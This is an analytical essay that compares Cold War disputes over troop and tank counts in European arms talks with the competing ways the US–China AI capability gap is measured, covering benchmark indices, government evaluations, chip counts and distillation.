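According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), neither alliance was in a hurry. Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing to bring American troops home, and the Nixon administration could answer that it should not withdraw troops unilaterally when it might trade their removal for Soviet withdrawals. The Soviet Union joined the talks mainly because the West would not otherwise join a conference on European security, which Moscow wanted much more.

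In July 1973, before the talks began, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet ground forces in the area from 390,000 to about 460,000 and warned that the true figure might be higher still. Two of Kissinger's aides, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, complained to him that the data were "turning to jelly". Their memorandum, in the State Department's diplomatic papers under *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, explains how the new estimate affected two American proposals.

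| Proposal | With 390,000 Soviet troops | With 460,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling on troops stationed abroad | US cuts 34,000, Soviet Union 83,000 | US cuts 34,000, Soviet Union 153,000 |
| Equal percentage cuts, large enough to reach parity | About 15%; US cuts 32,000 | 35–50%; US cuts 60,000–100,000 |

Under the equal ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to cut all 70,000 of the additional soldiers. The aides thought such a lopsided demand "ridiculous". Equal percentage cuts would have required the United States to withdraw far more men than it was willing to consider. A written record from the time shows that the higher estimate changed what the United States was prepared to propose, although neither proposal had reached the Soviet side.

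NATO opened in November by proposing a ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. It counted 777,000 of its own and estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000. In a first step, the United States would withdraw 29,000 men, and the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. The Warsaw Pact said the two sides were already equal and proposed that each cut about 17 per cent, but gave no figures for its own forces.

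Kissinger expected the NATO offer to fail. That August he had told Lord Carrington, the British defence minister, that no Soviet negotiator could persuade the Politburo to accept such terms. He said this almost three years before the Warsaw Pact presented any data that NATO could dispute.

### Why 150,000 men mattered so much

In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact finally presented its figures, declaring 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel in the area at the start of that year. NATO's estimate of the air force personnel was within 17,700 of the Pact's figure, but its estimate of the ground troops was more than 150,000 higher. The Eastern figures gave the two alliances almost equal armies, while the Western estimate put the Pact ahead by about 170,000 men.

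In June 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted NATO's ceiling of 700,000 troops, on condition that NATO accept the Eastern data. From then on, both sides agreed on the ceiling, so the size of the cuts depended on the starting troop counts.

| Ground troops | NATO | Pact, Eastern figures | Pact, Western estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength in January 1976 | about 791,000 | 805,000 | about 960,000 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | about 91,000 | 105,000 | more than 260,000 |

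If NATO had accepted the Eastern figures and they were wrong, the Pact would have removed 105,000 men and still had about 855,000 against NATO's 700,000. If the Pact had accepted the Western estimate and it was wrong, the Pact would have ended with about 545,000. Each side therefore had a serious reason to refuse the other's number, even if it was unsure of the truth.

The dispute also held up a freeze. In November 1980 the Pact proposed that neither alliance increase its forces for three years, using the data already presented. NATO wanted a freeze too, but only after the two sides had agreed on the data. A freeze would hardly have restrained NATO, since several of its members were under pressure to shrink their armies. But without an agreed starting figure, NATO could not have checked whether the Pact was complying.

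### Where the difference may have come from

Brady suggests that the alliances used different rules, with NATO counting everyone in an army uniform and the Pact counting those who did work that normally belonged to ground forces. The same person could therefore appear in one total but not the other without either side lying. Police-style security troops cannot explain the gap, because CIA (1973) notes that the Western estimates excluded them.

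NATO's method was also less reliable than it looked. According to a NATO working paper (1975), the alliance used actual active-duty numbers for most of its own forces but estimated the Pact's from agreed tables of how many men each type of unit should have. If Soviet units were short of men, the estimate would be too high. Jonathan Dean, who served on the American delegation from 1973 to 1981 and eventually led it, raised this possibility in January 1986, suggesting in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* that Soviet divisions in East Germany might be less ready for war than Western intelligence assumed.

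In that case, the transparency–security trade-off would have given the Soviet Union a reason to keep quiet. Detailed figures would have supported its position at Vienna and could have cleared it of lying, but they would also have revealed to NATO which divisions were under strength.

The two sides tried to explain the gap between their counts of Pact troops. In March 1978 they exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that most of the difference lay in the Soviet and Polish forces. NATO then asked for the strength of each division. The Pact replied that NATO was trying to gather intelligence, and NATO could not promise that more detail would settle the matter. New figures in June 1980 left a gap of about the same size. By 1986 Dean put it at about 180,000 troops.

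NATO was probably not inflating its estimate as a bargaining tactic. In an internal briefing, CIA (1976) used almost the same numbers, 950,000 for the Pact and 790,000 for NATO.

### Obstacle or cover

The CIA's *Miscellaneous* (1980), a translation of the Polish General Staff's secret report on a visit to Moscow that March, gives the best view of the dispute from the Warsaw Pact side. General Chervov, who ran the Soviet General Staff's office for negotiations, told the Poles that the real reason for the impasse was NATO's wish for military superiority, not the differences over data. He may have been repeating the official line, but he was speaking privately to allies, and most of the terms he objected to did not concern data. He complained that West Germany would not cut its army by a single soldier, that NATO would not freeze its forces during the talks, and that inspections would legalise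 spying.

The same report describes a conversation in the office of Ogarkov, who had by then become chief of the Soviet General Staff. New figures were due in Vienna, and the Soviet officers suggested that Poland declare a category of troops that it had previously left out. They said that it would be desirable for this category to total 13,000 men, and that the staff and students of aviation schools might be suitable. They also said that Poland must not appear to admit that it had been hiding anyone. The Poles made no promise and said that the idea needed more study.

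Both sides already knew about the category in question, and 13,000 men were less than a tenth of the gap, so the conversation does not prove fraud. It shows that these officers considered how a figure would look in Vienna as well as whether it was right. It also suggests why the Pact could not change its figure much. Hopmann (1978), in *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR*, describes how a negotiator who announces a firm position and then retreats from it makes his later statements harder to believe. Declared data can constrain a government in the same way. After 1976 the Pact could not raise its figure by 150,000 without appearing to admit that the first one was false.

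Bluth, who studied East German military records, finds that the Warsaw Pact sought to preserve its advantages in the talks while restricting West Germany's forces. This supports the view that the data dispute was a cover, since an alliance that wants to keep its lead will not accept a count that obliges it to give that lead up. For years the Pact also demanded separate national limits, chiefly to hold down the West German army, which made up nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. NATO objected that if Belgium, say, reduced its forces, no other member could then fill the gap, and even a perfect count of Soviet soldiers would not have settled this disagreement.

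But Soviet commanders may not have thought they were ahead. Bluth also finds that in the 1980s they saw the balance in conventional forces shifting towards the West. In one Pact document from 1987, NATO has one and a half times the Pact's strength, counted in divisions and brigades and adjusted for the smaller size of Pact divisions. Officers who believed that would have resisted unequal cuts even if they had privately accepted every Western troop figure.

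NATO tried twice to get round the data dispute. In December 1979 it proposed withdrawing 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers as a first step, so that the two sides would need to agree figures only for American and Soviet ground forces. The Pact offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet soldiers, in addition to the 20,000 whom Brezhnev was already pulling out of East Germany. The offers were only 10,000 men apart, but NATO still insisted on agreed data and the Pact still refused to supply more.

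The second attempt went much further. On 5 December 1985, at the urging of West Germany and Britain, NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on figures before making any cuts. The United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, and inspectors would then check a sample of the remaining units. Dean thought this could lead to rapid progress because the negotiators had settled many other points during the years of deadlock.

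Dropping NATO's demand for agreed data did not produce an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Force Reduction Talks Resume in Vienna* reported in May 1987 that the two sides were far apart on verification, and the talks closed in February 1989 with nothing signed. This suggests that the demand was not the only obstacle, since removing it should otherwise have produced at least a small agreement. The evidence is not conclusive, because Dean considered the inspections that NATO wanted excessive, so NATO had partly replaced one demand for information with another. By 1987 both alliances were also preparing for new talks covering the whole of Europe, which gave them less reason to rescue the old ones.

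The dispute over numbers was an obstacle to agreement on the 1978 terms, but it was probably not the main reason the talks failed for sixteen years. A shared figure would have helped only if one side had then accepted its consequences. On the count of 960,000, the Pact would have had to cut nearly three times as many troops as NATO, and there is no sign that its leaders would have agreed. Western governments were not desperate for a result either. The pressure to bring American troops home had faded by 1980, and some critics argued that an equal ceiling would hurt NATO, because Soviet reinforcements could return from across the border while American ones had to cross an ocean.

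### Tanks and artillery, 1988–91

The next negotiation tested this explanation because it began with equally contested figures. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that any data they published would have to be accurate. He said the West already knew the size of their forces to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, so it would notice if they understated their numbers, and inspectors would discover any overstatement. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records no objection.

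The Pact published its figures in January 1989, and they did not match NATO's at all. Among the comparisons that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed, the count of tanks is the strangest:

| | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's count | 51,500 | 16,424 |
| The Pact's count | 59,470 | 30,690 |

The Pact counted about 8,000 more tanks of its own than NATO attributed to it. But it also counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO did, partly because the two sides treated stored equipment differently. Even Western sources disagreed about which side had more troops. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* noted that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London had put NATO ahead, by 2.34 million to 2.14 million, whereas NATO put the Pact well ahead.

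Air & Space Forces Magazine called the discrepancy a major obstacle that negotiators would have to deal with before discussing cuts, but the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, warned in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* that figures "should not become an obstacle to politics". NATO's commander, General John Galvin, flatly rejected the claim of rough parity, but said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* that the data would help both sides understand each other.

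Shevardnadze turned out to be right. Talks began in March 1989, and on 19 November 1990 the 22 members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It set equal ceilings for each alliance on five types of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals, including a limit of 20,000 tanks each. The signatories declared 33,191 tanks for the Pact and 25,091 for NATO, so the Pact had to give up about 13,200 and NATO about 5,100. The Soviet government had resisted such unequal cuts for most of the MBFR talks. It accepted them now because its policy had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had already announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 men in the Soviet armed forces.

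The worst dispute over data came after the negotiators had finished. On 18 November, the day before the signing, each government presented lists of its units and weapons in Vienna. Within days, American officials suspected that the Soviet figures were too low by between 20,000 and 40,000 items, or 28 to 56 per cent of the 71,645 items the Soviet Union had declared. They thought the missing equipment included 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, 12,000 armoured vehicles, 12,000 artillery pieces and 3,000 combat aircraft.

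Soviet diplomats explained that the equipment had existed but was no longer in the area, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They said that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Between July 1988 and November 1990, Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles inside the area fell from 141,780 to 63,870. Shevardnadze had described the transfers in a letter to the American secretary of state, James Baker, five weeks before the treaty was signed.

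His figures proved largely accurate. In January 1991, American intelligence reduced the suspected discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, or about 3 to 4 per cent of what the Soviet Union had declared. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the issue could then no longer affect ratification. The Americans had overestimated the discrepancy by a factor of about ten, but their suspicion was understandable because the Soviet Union had legally saved tens of thousands of weapons from destruction by moving them out of the area just before the count.

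A smaller dispute over definitions was much harder to settle. The Soviet high command had reassigned three army divisions to the navy and created new coastal defence units, and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. This would have exempted 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 1,725 armoured vehicles. It also claimed an exemption for about 1,700 armoured vehicles belonging to the forces that operated its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had included all these weapons in its data. When Yazov refused to give way, James Woolsey, the American negotiator, told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". In February 1991 Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

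The compromise, reached that spring and formally accepted in June, resembled the bargain over the *Mutsu*. The Soviet Union kept the weapons in its naval units but counted them against its ceilings and promised to remove an equal number elsewhere. It could leave the missile forces' vehicles out of the total as long as it did not add to them. It made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, and to leave the results where satellites could see them. Bush submitted the treaty on 9 July.

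Even if the original American suspicion had been correct, the ceiling of 20,000 tanks would have stayed where it was. The Soviet Union would simply have had more to destroy, and inspectors could have looked for it. The MBFR negotiators had also agreed on a ceiling, but they had no inspections in place to catch a false declaration and no Soviet leader ready to make the larger cut. The five cases compare as follows:

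| Talks | What the parties counted | How visible it was | Whether the terms depended on the baseline | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | Tons of capital ships, including unfinished ones | High: foreign attachés could watch shipyards | Yes: the ratio was meant to reflect existing strength | Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for limits on Pacific bases, and kept the *Mutsu* |
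| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers on missile submarines, in service and under construction | High once launched, lower in the building halls | Partly: 740 set how many old launchers had to go, but the limit was 950 regardless | The United States accepted a generous Soviet figure |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | High: satellites could count them | Partly: the ceilings were fixed, but the size of the cuts was not | The Soviet Union declared figures that matched American intelligence |
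| MBFR, 1973–89 | Soldiers | Low: NATO estimated them from tables of unit strength | Yes: Pact cuts of 105,000 or more than 260,000 | NATO dropped its demand for agreed data in 1985, but the talks still failed |
| CFE, 1990–91 | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters | Medium: satellites, backed by inspections | Partly: the ceilings were fixed, but the size of the cuts was not | American intelligence largely accepted the Soviet count, and a bargain settled which units were covered |

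## How the US–China AI gap is measured and why the estimates differ

Negotiators in Vienna in 1990 argued about how many tanks each alliance had, but inspectors could count the tanks. Artificial intelligence has no comparable unit. People who compare the United States and China measure the gap in months, percentages of a test score or computer chips, and even those who use the same unit disagree. In July 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported that the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, thought China was six to 18 months behind. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who put the gap at two to three months.

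Both men were talking about AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The most capable models at any time are called the "frontier". The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek's main Chinese rivals are Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Researchers compare these companies' models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faulty programs.

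### Months behind on Epoch AI's index

The capability lag is the number of months one country takes to match a level of AI performance the other has reached. Measuring it requires a single scale for models tested on different benchmarks in different years. The research group Epoch AI builds one by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so that a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

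Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The scores behind these figures are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, with a confidence interval from 141.9 to 148.4. The two reference models are 20 points and about 13.5 months apart, so American developers were gaining roughly 1.5 points a month. At that pace, Qwen3's confidence interval alone spans more than four months of progress.

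The choice of date matters nearly as much. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so Alibaba came close to o3 about seven months after the announcement but only three months after the release. Either date is defensible, because OpenAI had the model by December but others could not test it until April.

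A lag can also be measured only once a Chinese model has matched the American one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 points in November 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2, released two weeks later, scored 144.6, so the length of that lag was still unknown. If the American lead starts to lengthen, an average of completed lags will be slow to reflect it.

### The American government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

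The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

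1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

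CAISI converted the score into months by finding the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro had looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The estimated gap was therefore about two months or about eight, depending on whether DeepSeek or CAISI chose the benchmarks.

CAISI's results show how the choice of test could matter this much.

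| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly kept up on well-known public tests but fell far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. A developer can tune a model for a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its estimate of an eight-month gap is therefore better supported than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

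CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag depends on its judgement that five fields should count equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test V4 Pro took, so it counted for as much as three mathematics tests together. Giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the estimated lag. CAISI's stated margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, does not account for this choice of weights. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about 460 points and eight months apart, 28 points is only about half a month of progress, so the margin makes the result look more certain than it is.

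CAISI and Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, both put the United States ahead but differ on the trend. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, whereas The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's index shows it holding roughly steady. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The difference may instead come from the scales they use. Artificial Analysis averages percentage scores, which leaves little room to separate strong models near 100 per cent, while CAISI uses a scale based on odds, which has no such ceiling.

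### Two verdicts on Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the commanding American lead was gone. It relied mainly on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Arena's general text ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world in July, and quoted the researcher Samm Sacks, who called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

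A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In one test, each model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The strongest models achieved this in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. It did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

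The evaluators did not convert these results into months. They based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on the 41 browser tasks alone, so it has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. AISI had earlier estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI put the lag at between six and ten months in early 2025 and found that it had since shrunk to between four and seven.

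Kimi K3 could build a web page that voters preferred, but it failed to take over a browser. Axios was right that the model had caught up for many commercial purposes, but went too far in concluding that the American lead had disappeared. A government that fears cyberattacks has more reason to look at the browser results than at the voters' preferences.

### The nine months reported in November

Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published on 27 November, that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The figure seems to come from DeepSeek. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models. They thought the gap could grow to nine months if they entirely lost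 access to distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one).

The nine-month figure is therefore a conditional projection, known publicly only second-hand, and it does not show that the gap had grown since CAISI's evaluation. The researchers estimated that DeepSeek was closer to the frontier in October than CAISI had found it to be in April. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given a much wider range of six to 18 months in July, but for China's AI industry as a whole.

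There are still reasons to expect Chinese AI development to slow. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its largest model, partly because of American companies' safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). New American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. If the limits cut off all of Moonshot's foreign computing power, they could also lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more. Such delays would take months to appear in any estimate of China's lag.

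### What a gap of 3 per cent means

Some of the best-known figures for the gap are percentages. The 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, put the American lead at 2.7 per cent. This figure comes from the Arena leaderboard, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score.

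Arena calculates its scores from the votes, much as chess federations rate players from their games. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. The model that is ahead by *d* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With *d* at 39, the American model wins about 56 per cent of the time and the Chinese model about 44 per cent.

The percentage adds no information, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the American model's lead to 1.6 per cent, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4 per cent, but the model would still win 56 per cent of comparisons in both cases. CAISI's scale also has an arbitrary zero, so it would be equally meaningless to divide the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro by V4 Pro's 800 and report an American lead of 58 per cent.

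Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes a separate series. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap in this series averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. China Daily reported that it was around 3 per cent by October. The June report refers to rankings on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on the share of questions they answer correctly. If the series is based on those scores, its scale has a true zero, because a model with no correct answers scores zero.

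Percentages of correct answers can also mislead because a benchmark on which the best models score close to 100 per cent will show a small gap between them, however far apart they are on harder work. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 got 96 per cent of the GPQA-Diamond science questions right and V4 Pro got 90 per cent. V4 Pro's score was about 6 per cent lower, but it made two and a half times as many mistakes. On the hacking challenges, where neither model was close to a perfect score, V4 Pro was 55 per cent behind.

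### How the gap can be both closed and eight months wide

A small difference in scores can take a long time to make up. Suppose the best score on Arena rises by five points a month. A Chinese model that trails its American rival by 39 points is then nearly eight months behind, although voters would still prefer it in 44 per cent of comparisons between the two. A newspaper report that users can barely tell the models apart and a government laboratory's estimate of an eight-month lag could therefore both be accurate. If the best score rose by ten points a month, the same gap would take about four months to close.

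Arena and CAISI also test different abilities. Most people who vote on Arena ask for things that several models already do well, such as an explanation or a simple program, so the "closed" gap mostly reflects everyday use. Style may also sway their votes. CAISI includes long, difficult tasks that weaker models fail outright, and the eight-month gap mostly reflects the hardest of these.

The estimates also depend on timing, because a comparison made just after a Chinese release will tend to show a narrower gap than one made just after an American release. Zhang described two to three months as about one generation of models, so a single release can change how close the two countries appear. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, and American companies have released stronger models since then.

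### Counting chips

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. It should be easier to measure than ability, because chips are physical objects. It is also where China is most clearly behind. Liang blamed China's lag mainly on limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Chan attributed the shortage to American controls on chip exports and Chinese companies' limited capital. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, calls China's deficit large and growing.

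Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The comparison does not give China's share of the world's compute, since a country could spread its chips over many smaller sites.

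*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure national shares directly, using public information on large groups of AI chips. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. If Chinese sites were twice as easy to find as sites elsewhere, China's true share would have been about 8 per cent. If they were half as easy to find, it would have been about 26 per cent. These two scenarios are hypothetical, but Chinese companies do have reasons to keep quiet about restricted chips. The figures are also old for such a fast-growing industry, and if CNAS is right about the growing deficit, China's share has fallen since.

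Estimates of how many chips China makes vary too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which would put 2025 at about 300,000. It also reported a target of up to 1.6 million "dies" for the whole product line. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's best chip combines two of them, so counting dies as chips doubles the figure for that model. Even a correct count is of little use unless the quality of each chip is also known, because Huawei's are less powerful than the best from the American company Nvidia.

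Smuggled chips add more uncertainty because the people involved have reason to hide how many they move. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and it is unclear which country those chips should count towards. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre increases what Chinese developers can do without adding to the stock of chips in China. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence before a foreign data centre can give a Chinese company access to computing power equal to about 750 or more Nvidia H100 chips. The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access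 to Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips.

### Unreleased models and secret programmes

All the lags above compare models that outsiders could test, but developers also have models they have not released. In January 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, suggested that the gap might actually be widening, because some of the best American models were not public. The remark is more credible because someone in Tang's position would gain more attention by saying that China had caught up. But Tang could not see American laboratories' unreleased models either.

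The correction would be simple if the delays were known:

true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose that the public lag is eight months, American companies wait four months and Chinese companies wait one. The true lag is then 11 months. OpenAI waited almost four months between announcing o3 and releasing it, and had presumably finished much of the work before the announcement. A Chinese company that held its models back for longer than its American rivals would make the public lag too large.

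An unreleased model matters more if its developer can use it for research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. A company could therefore benefit from a model for months before any outside tester saw it. Axios noted that when Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were already building its next competitors.

Public tests reveal even less about the AI that governments use. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. The American armed forces want the same, and neither country submits military systems to public benchmarks. A state that adapts a commercial model may gain from data or equipment that the public version lacks, or it may be using an old model because approval takes years. The published estimates of the lag don't show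 which is the case.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Distillation gives a developer some of the results of a rival's work without the full cost. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns by companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

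These counts do not measure how much the companies learned. A few thousand well-chosen answers might improve a model more than millions of routine ones, and Anthropic can only count the exchanges it detects. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for stricter controls. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are close because of distillation and loopholes in export rules, although it accepts that they have world-class talent.

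Analysts whom Osmonbekov cites also credit more efficient methods. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53 per cent, though on another it cost 41 per cent more. This gives the analysts' view some support, because copying answers does not by itself make a model cheap to run.

If DeepSeek is three to six months behind the frontier and would be nine months behind without distillation, as its researchers estimate, then distillation saves the company roughly three to six months. That is a large part of the gap, but a nine-month lag would still be shorter than Liang's upper figure for the whole industry. This calculation is only as reliable as the researchers' estimate, an internal judgement that reached the public through a news report.

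The recent safeguards could provide a better test. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese progress should slow once American companies block it. But the new chip rules arrived at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown. Moonshot has also got around the safeguards by turning to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

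### Where China may be ahead

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to power new data centres. A shortage of chips limits this advantage for now, but it could matter much more if Chinese chip production grew.

China also leads in factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, 54 per cent of the world's total. Many of these machines repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figure reflects China's strength in manufacturing more than in software.

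AI adoption is harder to judge. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts the US focus on costly frontier models with a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid use across the economy. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in fields such as manufacturing, health care and education. The programme sets out the government's goals, but factories may adopt AI more slowly than planned.

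Developers outside China also use its models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used in the 30 days to early October 2026, handling about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third, with about 55 trillion. But OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its users may be unusually willing to switch to a cheaper model. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Chinese models are popular among OpenRouter's users, but weak evidence of their popularity worldwide.

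### The measures compared

| Measure | Latest value | Who is ahead | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag, Epoch AI | Seven months on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 | United States | Imprecise scores, and the choice between announcement and release dates |
| Capability lag, CAISI | About eight months, spring 2026 | United States | Choice and weighting of benchmarks |
| Capability lag, DeepSeek's researchers | Three to six months, October 2026; nine projected without distillation | United States | An internal judgement, known second-hand |
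| Hacking ability, Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models, July 2026 | United States | Few tests |
| Arena score | 39 points, reported as 2.7 per cent, in the 2026 AI Index | United States, narrowly | Voters' tastes, and a percentage with an arbitrary zero |
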